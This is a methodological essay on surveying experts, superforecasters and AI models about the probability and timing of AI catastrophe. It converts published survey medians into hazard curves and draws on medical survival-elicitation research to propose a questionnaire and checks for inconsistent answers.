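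The Forecasting Research Institute uses this format in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One of its questions produced the 62% quoted in the previous section, the median expert's probability that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reported medians of 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Supposing that such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these shares by each group's overall probability gives the following curves, which are a calculation from the published medians and not a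 result that the institute reported:

| Group | By 2031 | By 2035 | By end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 15.5% | 31% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 17.5% | 35% | 70% |

The superforecasters' figure is 1.13 times the experts' in every column. The groups differ slightly on whether AI will cause such an event by 2050, but not on when. If the institute had asked only for probabilities at these three dates, the gap would have grown from 2 points to 8, and a reader might have thought superforecasters were especially worried about the 2040s.

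The agreement on timing rests on two matching years, and answers in whole years may hide small differences. Some experts presumably think AI could do this much damage after 2050, so the experts' remaining 38% isn't the probability that it never will.

In the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May, panelists forecast whether AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, when. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much to run as the human labor. The median expert gave an 80% probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050,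 with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Multiplied out, this gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% before 2100. The institute's heading for these results describes "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which many readers will take to mean an even chance of AGI by 2050. On the multiplied curve, the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. (This assumes that the curve is straight between 2050 and 2065.)

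Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047. The two groups therefore give AGI the same probability but differ by three years on when it will arrive. Their disagreement about the harm event is over its probability, which differs by 8 percentage points, since they gave the same timing.

The same correction matters for comparing LEAP with the February survey. The safety leaders' median year, 2033, is when their overall probability reaches 50%. The LEAP experts' overall probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s, so the gap is about 25 years, rather than the 17 years between 2033 and the experts' median of 2050. The gap would probably be wider if both groups had used the same definition, since the safety leaders' AGI must also be able to do most physical jobs. One safety leader would have answered one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

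The years in the second part also depend on the outer date in the first. If LEAP had asked about AGI before 2065 instead of 2100, experts with the same beliefs would have given a 60% probability, and their median year, assuming AGI arrived by then, would have been about 2045. Two surveys can therefore report median years five years apart even if their respondents hold the same beliefs, so a published median year should always come with its outer date.

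Multiplying a group's median answers only approximates its median probability that an event happens by a given date. For example, three panelists might give an event a 20%, 60% and 90% chance of ever happening, and put 90%, 50% and 20% of that chance before 2035. Their probabilities that it happens before 2035 are then 18%, 30% and 18%, with a median of 18%. But the medians of their original answers are 60% and 50%, which multiply to 30%. A survey organizer can avoid the problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

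### The risk in the next period

The question that most directly measures the hazard assumes survival up to some date: "Suppose it is 1 January 2050 and no AI catastrophe has happened. What is the probability that one happens in the next ten years?" An answer of 10% corresponds to a steady hazard of −ln(0.9)/10, or 1.05% a year. To build a whole curve, the interviewer repeats the question for successive periods and multiplies the chances of surviving each one. If the answers for three decades are 5%, 10% and 4%, the chance of surviving all three is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.96, or 82%, and the cumulative incidence is 18%.

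Any set of answers to these questions is logically possible, whereas probabilities given for several dates can contradict each other. Statisticians sometimes ask the same kind of question about patients. In an example from the paper on *survextrap*, a software package for extending survival curves beyond the available data, experts judge that people alive 40 years after diagnosis have a 72% chance of surviving the following year, give or take about 2 percentage points. The software treats this judgement as data from following 1,000 such people for a year and counting the survivors.

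Most people know roughly what it means to be alive 40 years after a diagnosis, but it is much less clear what the world would be like in 2050 if there had been no AI catastrophe. One respondent may imagine that powerful AI has existed for twenty years without causing serious harm, and another that nobody has managed to build it. The first has good reason to feel safer, while the second may think all the danger is still ahead. They would give different answers about the remaining risk even if they agreed completely about both worlds.

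This format doesn't separate whether from when either. LEAP's figures imply that if no major harm event has happened by 2035, the experts' chance of one by the end of 2050 is (62 − 31)/(100 − 31), or 45%, and the superforecasters' is 54%. These conditional forecasts differ by a factor of 1.2, while the groups' original forecasts for 2050 differed by a factor of 1.13, even though their timing distributions are identical. The gap grows because years without an event are less reassuring to people who started out more confident that it would happen.

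### How doctors forecast survival

Health economists have long asked experts for survival curves. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost. That depends on how long patients live, but the trial of a new cancer drug may have followed them for only a year or two. Statistical models that fit the trial data equally well can give very different long-run forecasts, so drug companies ask doctors which forecast is plausible.

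Health technology assessments rarely use careful methods to elicit expert estimates of long-term survival. In *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, Forsyth, Uttley and colleagues (2025) found only six published studies and four recent NICE appraisals of cancer treatments that had used a structured method. They concluded that the current methods and reporting were "not fit for purpose". AI forecasters can borrow ideas from this field, but they probably won't find many proven techniques.

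Most of the six studies adapted the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which every expert reads the same evidence and then makes judgements alone. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers and leads a discussion. The group then tries to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to all the experts, which is easier than getting them to agree with each other.

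*Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival* (Cope, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) describes a study close to what an AI forecaster would want to do. A trial of a new cell therapy had reported a year and a half of results. Seven doctors who treat children and young adults with leukemia estimated how many patients would be alive after two, three, four and five years, each time giving the highest plausible value, then the lowest, then the most likely. They entered their answers with a slider that ruled out impossible ones, such as survival rising over time.

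The researchers needed hazards for their model, but they asked the doctors about survival because they thought it would be more intuitive, then converted the answers. Their final curve, which combined the trial with the doctors' estimates, had 67.5% of patients alive at two years, 61.1% at three, 57.2% at four and 54.9% at five. Among patients alive at the start of each year, the risk of dying during it therefore fell from about 9.5% in the third year to 6.4% in the fourth and 4.0% in the fifth (calculated from the published curve).

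Later trial results showed 66% survival at two years. The doctors' combined curve was very close to this, although six of the seven had been too pessimistic. This is encouraging, but two years was the easiest of the four dates to predict, only six months beyond the data the doctors had seen. Cope and colleagues asked about survival only up to five years, because earlier models had assumed that anyone alive by then would survive long term. Two of the doctors strongly agreed with this assumption, two agreed but thought late relapses were possible, and three believed that earlier relapses and treatments might still affect survival. The questionnaire therefore ended too early to capture their most important disagreement, which was about whether the patients were cured.

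Methodologists disagree about how many dates to ask experts about. In *Extrapolating Survival from Randomized Trials Using External Data*, Jackson, Stevens and colleagues (2017) point out that one survival probability can determine a hazard only if the hazard is constant. If 20% of patients survive five years, the constant hazard is −ln(0.2)/5, or 0.32 a year. Estimating a changing hazard requires probabilities for several dates. But in the NICE-funded guide *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes*, Oakley, Ren and colleagues (2025) advise against asking about several dates by default. They suspect that doctors who have given a figure for one date will answer for the others by drawing a smooth-looking curve, which would add no medical knowledge.

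The case for asking about several dates is stronger for AI than for patient survival. A clinical trial already provides the early part of a patient survival curve, so one late point and a rough idea of the shape are often enough to choose between models. For AI, the only data on the early part of the curve is that the catastrophe hasn't happened yet. The worry about smooth curves still applies, which is a reason to choose dates that give respondents different things to think about, such as the next decade and the next millennium, rather than 2040, 2045 and 2050.

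Oakley and colleagues recommend combining the single date with a discussion of hazards. The doctors list everything that might raise the risk of death in later years, then everything that might lower it, before saying which they expect to have the larger effect. None of the six published studies had included such a discussion. The doctors need some training first, because survival curves mislead people. If 100 patients fall to 50 after one year and to none after two, the yearly risk of death doubles from 50% to 100%, but the straight line on the graph looks like a steady risk.

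The guide also describes an optional test. After the doctors have given their estimates, the facilitator shows them what would happen if the hazard stopped changing. In one example, a hazard that stayed constant after day 100 would leave between 4% and 23% of patients alive on day 250. A doctor who thinks that 30% might survive must believe that the hazard could fall, and can revise the estimate if that seems wrong. An estimate inside the range doesn't show whether the doctor expects the hazard to change.

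This test also works for AI, without medical data. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2036 and 10% by the end of 2100. If the hazard stayed constant at the level that gives the first figure, the chance by 2100 would be 32%, so these answers imply that the danger will fade considerably. Many respondents will agree when this is pointed out, but others will realize they hadn't meant to say anything about the danger fading.

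Two of the six studies asked conditional questions. In one, by Willigers and colleagues, doctors estimated twenty-year survival twice, first assuming that 40% of patients were alive at ten years and then assuming that 70% were. The two answers show how much the ten-year result would change a doctor's twenty-year estimate, which separate estimates for ten and twenty years can't show. The equivalent question for AI is how safe the next century would be if this one passed without a catastrophe.

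None of this evidence directly compares the two formats. Oakley and colleagues argue from principle and from seven exercises they ran, not from an experiment in which some doctors gave survival probabilities and others gave hazards. A later case study, *Informing Overall Survival Extrapolation in Health Technology Assessment Using Structured Expert Elicitation*, followed their advice with five lung cancer specialists. The specialists were able to give probabilities for survival at four years, but that doesn't mean the probabilities were right.

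A doctor who says that 30% of patients will survive is estimating a proportion that someone will eventually count, and can sensibly add that it might be anywhere from 20% to 45%. There is only one human civilization, so a 30% chance that it survives already expresses uncertainty, and asking for a range around it mostly confuses people. SHELF's method of asking for a median and quartiles works better for AI if it is applied to the year of the catastrophe, because the year, like the doctor's proportion, is an unknown quantity.

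### Eight questions about AI catastrophe

The following questionnaire mainly uses the "whether, then when" format and adds the other formats where they help. It asks about a broad event and a narrow one. The broad event, an *AI catastrophe*, happens the first time that either AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years or people go five years unable to shut down the AI systems that run most of the world's power grids and armed forces. Its date is the end of the five years. The narrow event is human extinction caused by AI, which always counts as an AI catastrophe too. Respondents should account for whatever laws, pauses and accidents they expect, and the form should accept probabilities as small as one in a million.

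1. "Divide 100% between three possibilities: an AI catastrophe happens before the year 3000, the first one happens later, or there is never one." The outer date makes the ultimate probability definite. Keeping "later" apart from "never" shows how much the outer date cuts off. Bert would answer 39, 1 and 60, so for him it hardly matters.

2. "Suppose that an AI catastrophe happens before 3000. By what year is it as likely as not to have happened? By what year is there a 25% chance, and a 75% chance?" This gives the timing distribution. It comes before any question about a nearer date because, as Oakley and colleagues note, asking people for their own values avoids suggesting any to them. They also offer a check. The three years divide the future up to 3000 into four periods, and a respondent who could win a prize by picking the right one should have no favorite.

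3. "What is the probability of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2036? By the end of 2100?" Bert's 25% year is 2109, so the previous answers say almost nothing about how he sees the coming decade, which is the period that governments care about most. The figure for 2100 also allows a comparison with earlier surveys, provided that their definitions are close enough.

4. "Suppose that it is 1 January 2101 and there has been no AI catastrophe. What is the probability of one in the next hundred years?" Bert would say 10% and Dan less than 1%, although they agree about 2100. It is the only item that asks directly whether a quiet century would be reassuring.

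5. "Suppose that an AI catastrophe happens before 3000. What is the probability that AI makes humanity extinct at the same time or within the following 300 years?" Multiplying this by the first answer gives a probability for the narrow event without forcing it onto the same clock as the broad one. The limit of 300 years is Greenblatt's. A much shorter limit would leave out the slow extinctions that some people expect after a takeover.

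6. "What is the probability that powerful AI exists before 3000? If it does, by what year is it as likely as not to exist?" Powerful AI can keep the 2023 study's definition. This item separates views about the pace of progress from views about the danger.

7. "Suppose that powerful AI arrives and there has been no AI catastrophe before it. What is the probability of one within ten years of its arrival? Within a hundred years?" Gwen and Hugo, who expected powerful AI twenty years apart, would both answer 20% and 20%. Someone who thinks that humanity will live alongside powerful AI for a long time before the danger peaks would give a much higher figure for a hundred years than for ten.

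8. "Suppose that there is no AI catastrophe before 3000. Divide 100% between the main reasons: nobody built powerful AI, people made it permanently safe, something else wiped out humanity, or the danger was still there and nothing had happened yet." Two people who both think that catastrophe will probably never come may have opposite reasons, and evidence that reassures one of them may mean nothing to the other. This does in numbers what the doctors' conversation about hazards does in words. A respondent who puts a large share on the last reason should also have put something on "later" in the first item.

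That makes eighteen numbers in all. In Oakley and colleagues' experience, an interviewer would be better than an online form, because experts filling in a survey alone may rush, and even after training some make judgements they would quickly change on seeing other people's. A survey with room for only a few numbers should keep the first two items, which take six numbers and together separate π from G.

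## Checking the answers for known errors

Suppose a respondent to this questionnaire gives a 5% chance of AI catastrophe by 2036, 5% by 2100 and 5% by 3000. These answers imply a hazard of about 0.5% a year for ten years and zero after that. They could come from someone who believes that all the danger lies in the coming decade, or from someone who thinks of AI catastrophe as a 5% risk and wrote the same figure three times without paying much attention to the dates.

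### Answers that ignore the date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that tried three wordings of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw at most one wording.

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
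|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The hundred-year limit lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points and left the median at 5%. Because people tend to give round numbers, many answers can change without moving the median. The mean is more sensitive but also noisy. Judging by the published standard deviations, the true difference in means could plausibly be anything from zero to about 4 points.

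Perhaps the researchers expect any catastrophe to come within a century. Taken literally, the means put 89% of the risk in the next hundred years. If humanity gets through that period without an AI catastrophe, the chance of ever suffering one is only 2%. (These figures are calculated from the published means; the survey did not report them.) That could fit with the researchers' median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. But their median date for the full automation of labor was 2116, seven years before the century ends. If a catastrophe requires AI that can do every job, about half of the risk or more should fall after the century.

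The other possibility is that many respondents hardly considered the date, and the question about control gives some reason to suspect this. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction that way can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its mean was 3.2 points higher and its median was double. Much smaller samples in 2022 had shown the same pattern. The narrower wording should have lowered the answers, but it raised them by more than the hundred-year limit lowered them. This doesn't prove that anyone ignored the date, but it makes the 1.8-point difference far too small to support a timing distribution.

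A question about the risk remaining after a century without an AI catastrophe, like the fourth in the questionnaire, would have helped. Someone who expects catastrophe soon or never would answer close to zero, while someone with a single figure in mind for AI risk would probably say 5% again.

People seem to pay more attention to dates when they see several at once. Comerford and Robinson (2017), in *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life*, asked 220 people in the UK about their chances of living to, or dying by, the ages of 65, 75, 85 and 95. Only six gave answers that implied the same chance of being alive at all four ages (three of them chose 50%). But people can also infer from a list of four ages that their answers should differ, and some may adjust their figures for that reason alone.

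Even forecasters who have thought hard about AI can underestimate how long a forecast period is. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, one skeptic raised their forecast of catastrophe by 2100 from 0.05% to 0.07%, partly because they decided that 77 years was a very long time to be so certain about.

### Dates or probabilities, percentages or odds

Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the probability of AI milestones by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and the other half for the number of years until their probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the first group reached 50% after 34 years and the second after 17. If the hazard were constant, those answers would correspond to 2% and 4% a year.

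The 2016 and 2022 surveys had shown a gap in the same direction. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. The 2047 date therefore combines answers that pointed to about 2040 in one group and about 2057 in the other, even though people were assigned to the groups at random.

Some of the 25-year gap between the AI safety leaders' and the LEAP experts' forecasts of AGI could come from the answer format rather than from their beliefs. Only the safety leaders answered purely in years, the format that produced earlier dates in the researchers' survey.

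Research on life expectancy suggests that there is no standard correction for the difference between formats. Rappange, van Exel and Brouwer (2016), in *A short note on measuring subjective life expectancy*, used both formats with one representative Dutch sample. The respondents' probabilities of reaching various ages implied an average lifespan of 83.6 years, but the ages they named averaged 80.2. Probabilities gave the later date, as they did for AI. In Comerford and Robinson's study, however, the answers of people who gave probabilities of dying by various ages implied lives nine years shorter than the answers of people who named the age they would die by. The practical solution is to use one format for everyone whose views are to be compared, or to assign formats at random and report the gap.

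The questions respondents have just considered may also affect their forecasts. The 2116 date for full automation of labor is surprisingly late compared with the 2047 date for machines that can do every task, since such machines could presumably do every job. But before answering about all jobs, respondents had forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues suggest that considering specific examples may have changed people's expectations, though they can't rule out other differences between the questions as the cause.

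The largest effect of question format on record comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk. The median estimate of the risk from AI was 5% in one version and about 1 in 15 million in another, which is 750,000 times lower. In the version with the lower estimate, respondents answered in odds and saw example odds for unlikely events. An analyst who combined a percentage for 2100 with odds for 2036 could mistake this format effect for a belief that almost all the risk comes after 2036.

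It isn't clear which of these figures is closer to what people believe. Examples of very rare events may lower people's answers, while a box marked "%" may encourage them to write a whole number. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, was surprised by the size of the effect. The employee's guess, which is plausible, was that it had probably influenced the tournament's own forecasters less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

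Asking people to choose a range can also distort the mean. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put the undated extinction question to people attending a talk by Soares at Harvard. Before the talk, the mean among the 89 people they could match across both surveys was 50.5%, compared with the AI researchers' 16.2%. Much of that gap presumably reflects who goes to such a talk, and Kestin and Soares had also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. But they also replaced the blank box with seven ranges and counted each answer as the middle of its range. Someone who believed 5%, the researchers' median, would have ticked "5–20%" and counted as 12.5%. A skeptic who believed 0.12% would have counted as 2.5%, about twenty times too high.

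A blank box avoids this, but then people have to count zeros. One skeptic in the 2023 collaboration explained that a first forecast of one in ten million had been a typo for one in a million. The table in Rosenberg and colleagues' report lists that first forecast as 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, so somebody probably also confused a proportion with a percentage. Neither error affects the group's median, but the second alone would change the geometric mean of the eleven skeptics' forecasts by a factor of about 1.5. A form can prevent most of these errors by displaying each answer in a second format, such as "0.0001%, or 1 in 1,000,000".

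### Forecasting the world or forecasting a panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average LEAP expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had instead asked the experts what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard first noticed the problem and quoted the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025).

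titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why this matters with an imaginary expert who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. This expert also thinks that the panel would recognize rapid progress 90% of the time, and would wrongly declare it 20% of the time if progress were slower. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

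Forecasting the percentage of panelists who will choose "rapid" is a different task again. Suppose the expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The probability-weighted average of these shares is again 36%, but the median is 20%. To score well, the expert should report the average if the organizers penalize squared errors, as they did here, and the median if they penalize absolute errors. The same belief could therefore produce an answer of 20%, 23% or 36%, depending on how the expert understood the task. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it.

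The institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists. Its researchers also defended asking about the panel, arguing that its votes can be counted in 2030, while there is no objective way to score a forecast of "rapid progress" itself. titotal accepts the point and suggests asking respondents first for their own probability of rapid progress, then for the probability that the panel will choose it.

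Other forecasts also depend on a panel's verdict, including the LEAP experts' 80% for AGI before 2100. In the 2023 collaboration, powerful AI would count as having arrived once more than 60% of a panel of American economists agreed. These questions stated their rules openly, but the rules still affect the curve. If a forecaster expects economists to take five years to recognize powerful AI, the whole curve moves five years later. If the forecaster thinks they might never agree, the ultimate probability falls, even though the forecast of the technology is unchanged.

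### What people get wrong about their own deaths

Survey researchers have asked people for decades how long they expect to live. Actuaries know the true death rates at each age, so researchers can find some errors in people's answers that nobody could find in a forecast of AI catastrophe.

Small changes in a question's wording have large effects on the answers. *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, by Payne, Sagara and colleagues, reports three studies with 2,300 respondents in total. People expected to live seven to nine years longer when asked for their chances of living to various ages than when asked for their chances of dying by those ages. Comerford and Robinson got a similar result with probabilities, but the effect reversed when they asked for a single age. People then named a later age for "die by" than for "live to", by three years in the first study and about two in a representative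 British sample. Comerford and Robinson couldn't say why.

When giving probabilities, people may exaggerate the chance of whichever event they are asked about. For example, someone who believes there is a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 and habitually adds five points would say 15% when asked about catastrophe. Asked about humanity avoiding catastrophe, they would say 95%, which implies a risk of 5%. The first answer implies a hazard about three times as high as the second. An interviewer can detect this by asking half of a group about catastrophe and the other half about avoiding it, then checking whether the two averages add up to 100%.

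An answer of 50% needs particular care, because some people use it to mean "I have no idea". Comerford and Robinson cite the 2006 round of the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, in which 23% of respondents gave a 50% chance of living to 75. When asked a follow-up question, only 37% of those people said they thought living to 75 and dying before it were equally likely. A similar follow-up would be just as useful when people give AI catastrophe a 50% chance.

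People also draw their survival curves too flat. In *Subjective Survival Probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study*, Elder found that many respondents didn't account for yearly death rates rising with age. Grevenbrock, Groneck and colleagues call this flatness bias in *Cognition, Optimism and the Formation of Age-Dependent Survival Beliefs*. In *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle found that younger people overestimate their risk of dying soon, while older people overestimate their chances of living a long time. They attribute both errors to the causes of death that come most easily to mind at each age. Elder warns that the way the questions were framed might be responsible instead.

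If AI forecasters have a similar habit, it could make a steady danger look like one that fades. Suppose that a forecaster believes in a constant hazard of 0.5% a year but reports the near and distant probabilities too close to the middle one:

| | By 2036 | By 2100 | By 2226 | Hazard to 2036 | Hazard 2037–2100 | Hazard 2101–2226 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 5% | 31% | 63% | 0.5% a year | 0.5% a year | 0.5% a year |
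| Answers | 18% | 31% | 47% | 2.0% a year | 0.3% a year | 0.2% a year |

The answers imply that the danger falls by nine tenths, which the forecaster doesn't believe. The error is easy to miss because the answers look reasonable and rise with time, as they should. There are no mortality statistics for civilizations to check the answers against, so the only way to find the error is to ask the forecaster whether they think the danger fades.

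### Answers that can't all be true

Some errors are easier to catch because they break the rules of probability. A participant in the 2022 tournament later wrote online that some forecasters had given an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and that one had put the number of people who will live in the future below 100. This is one person's recollection. The participant did not say how many forecasters made such errors, and hoped that the organizers had filtered these answers out.

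The error is also fairly common in surveys about survival. In Comerford and Robinson's study, 28 of the 220 people who gave probabilities implied that they were more likely to be alive at an older age than at a younger one. Of these, 24 had been asked about dying, so some may have answered as if asked about living. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* reports that older Indians and older Americans make this kind of mistake at similar rates.

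The pattern of the numbers can suggest what went wrong. Someone who gives 99%, 95% and 90% for catastrophe by three successive dates has probably given the chances of avoiding it. Someone who gives 6% by 2030 and 4% by 2050 may have meant 4% *between* 2030 and 2050, which would make the total by 2050 10%.

Group medians can hide these errors. If three people's probabilities go from 1% to 3%, from 2% to 4% and from 8% to 2%, the median rises from 2% to 3% even though the third person's probability falls. The checks therefore have to use each person's answers.

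Rosenberg and colleagues did this in the 2023 collaboration. For each possible piece of evidence, participants gave the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100, the probability that the evidence would appear by a certain date (usually 2030), and the probability of catastrophe if it did. Together these imply a fourth number, the probability of catastrophe if the evidence doesn't appear. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 1% chance, the evidence a 10% chance, and catastrophe a 50% chance if the evidence appears. The chance of getting both the evidence and catastrophe is then 5%, which is more than the 1% total for catastrophe, so the fourth number would have to be negative.

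The researchers asked people with impossible answers to revise them. They dropped six of the 647 sets of forecasts because the answers were still impossible or had not been revised. They also dropped seven sets in which the fourth number was exactly 0% or 100%, which they thought were probably mistakes. In total, they dropped 13 sets, or 2%. The low figure is a good sign that participants took care, but it doesn't measure how well they handled time, because the check compared conditional forecasts, not forecasts for different dates. It also leaves out errors that people corrected when asked.

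For forecasts of when an AI catastrophe might happen, an interviewer could check each person's answers as follows:

1. Check that the probabilities never fall from one date to a later one, and query any that stay exactly the same. The conditional answers have to fit as well. Someone who gives 9% by the end of 2100, 10% before 3000, and a 10% chance in the century after 2100 if nothing has happened by then has implied 18% by the end of 2200, which is already more than their figure for 3000.

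2. Check that the probabilities for separate periods, together with "never" or "later", add up to 100% for each person. Medians needn't add up. In the 2023 collaboration, participants gave probabilities that one of a set of bad outcomes from AI would first occur before 2100, in 2100–2200, in 2200–3023, or not in the next thousand years. The skeptics' medians were 7.6%, 12%, 20% and 70%, a total of 109.6%. Their risk over the thousand years is therefore about 40% if we add up the first three medians and 30% if we subtract the last from 100%. The concerned group's medians add up to 99%.

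3. Work out the implied hazard and describe it in ordinary words. The person who gave 5% for every date should hear, "You are saying that if we reach 2037 without a catastrophe, there is no danger for the next thousand years. Is that what you think?" Dropping such answers automatically, as Rosenberg and colleagues dropped their zeros, would be a mistake here, because some people do think that the danger will pass completely.

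4. Show people their own curve and invite them to revise it. One useful prompt is whether they expect to change their minds. A skeptic in the 2023 collaboration saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, and then realized that the forecast must already be too low. They multiplied it by ten. (A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later.) The interviewer should keep the original answers too, because a smooth curve on a screen may persuade people to accept a shape that they never had in mind.

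## Computing hazard curves from forecasts at several dates

To tell people how much danger their answers imply in each period, an interviewer has to turn a few probabilities into hazards. The calculation takes three steps for each pair of neighboring dates:

1. Subtract the probability of catastrophe by each date from 1 to get the survival probability, S. On the day of the forecast, S is 1.
2. Divide S at the start of the period by S at the end and take the natural logarithm. Because S(t) = exp(−H(t)), this is the hazard added up over the period.
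3. Divide by the number of years in the period.

Average hazard = ln(S at start / S at end) / years

When the probabilities are small, dividing the rise in F by the number of years gives almost the same answer. When they are larger, this shortcut gives too low a figure. If someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% by one date and 75% by a date ten years later, the shortcut gives 2.5% a year, but the hazard is ln(0.50/0.25)/10, or 6.9% a year. The hazard is higher because it counts only the cases where the catastrophe hasn't happened yet, which make up just half of the total probability at the first date.

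### What LEAP's experts expect

The ninth wave of LEAP, in May and June 2026, asked for the probability that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' medians as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. If each date means the end of the year, the hazards are as follows. (The hazards here and below are calculations from published medians, not results that the institute reported.)

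| Period | Years | F at start | F at end | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to end of 2030 | 4.6 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.065% a year |
| 2031–2050 | 20 | 0.3% | 2% | 0.086% a year |
| 2051–2100 | 50 | 2% | 5% | 0.062% a year |

The experts' probability rises from 0.3% for 2030 to 5% for 2100 because the later periods are longer. The hazard hardly changes, so the increase doesn't mean that the experts expect AI to become far more dangerous. The slightly higher hazard between 2031 and 2050 may come from rounding, because a constant hazard of 0.07% a year would give 0.32%, 1.7% and 5.1%, which round to the three published figures.

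This flatness is strange, since it implies that an average year in the 2070s is about as dangerous as 2028, when AI will presumably be much weaker. Perhaps many experts see AI as a steady background risk. Or each may expect a dangerous period at a different time, so the peaks disappear in the medians.

Each hazard is also an average over its period. The experts' 0.086% for 2031–2050 could mean 0.086% in each of those years, or 0.86% a year in 2031 and 2032 and zero for the next eighteen years. The probability of catastrophe by the end of 2032 is about 0.5% in the first case and 2% in the second. Someone deciding how quickly to pass a law would want to know which case applies, but can't work it out from the three answers.

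### Slow and rapid progress

The panel's forecasts under slow and rapid progress convert in the same way. In the slow scenario, as the Forecasting Research Institute describes it, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The medians quoted earlier (0.08%, 1% and 2% for slow progress, 1%, 5% and 10% for rapid) give these hazards:

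| Period | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to end of 2030 | 0.017% a year | 0.22% a year | 13 |
| 2031–2050 | 0.046% a year | 0.21% a year | 4.5 |
| 2051–2100 | 0.020% a year | 0.11% a year | 5.3 |

Under rapid progress, the hazard starts immediately, stays level until 2050 and then halves. Under slow progress, it is highest between 2031 and 2050. Even in the second half of the century, it is only a fifth as high as under rapid progress, so the forecasts show no sign before 2100 of catastrophes that slow progress has merely delayed.

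The scenarios also provide a check on the overall forecasts. A person's overall probability should be the average of their probabilities in each scenario, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the overall medians would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress from the 2030 figures, 25% from the 2050 figures and 38% from the 2100 figures. A consistent person's figures would imply the same chance each time, because the scenario is determined by 2030. But rounding could explain most of the difference, and progress could easily fall between slow and rapid, so this is not a strong reason to distrust the answers.

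### What AI models expect

The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects weekly forecasts from AI models in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. On 10 September 2026 the models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, the medians over the same periods were 0.04%, 1.1%, 8.5% and 19%.

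| Period | Hazard, AI | Hazard, any cause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to September 2027 | 0.01% a year | 0.04% a year | 0.03% a year |
| September 2027 to end of 2030 | 0.14% a year | 0.32% a year | 0.18% a year |
| 2031–2050 | 0.29% a year | 0.39% a year | 0.1% a year |
| 2051–2100 | 0.14% a year | 0.24% a year | 0.1% a year |

Unlike the experts' curve, the AI models' curve has a clear peak that rounding can't explain. The models' hazard for AI doubles after 2030 and then halves after 2050, roughly what we would expect from a step risk whose date is uncertain. The models and the human experts disagree most about 2031–2050, when the models' hazard is 3.3 times the experts', compared with 1.7 times up to 2030 and 2.2 times after 2050.

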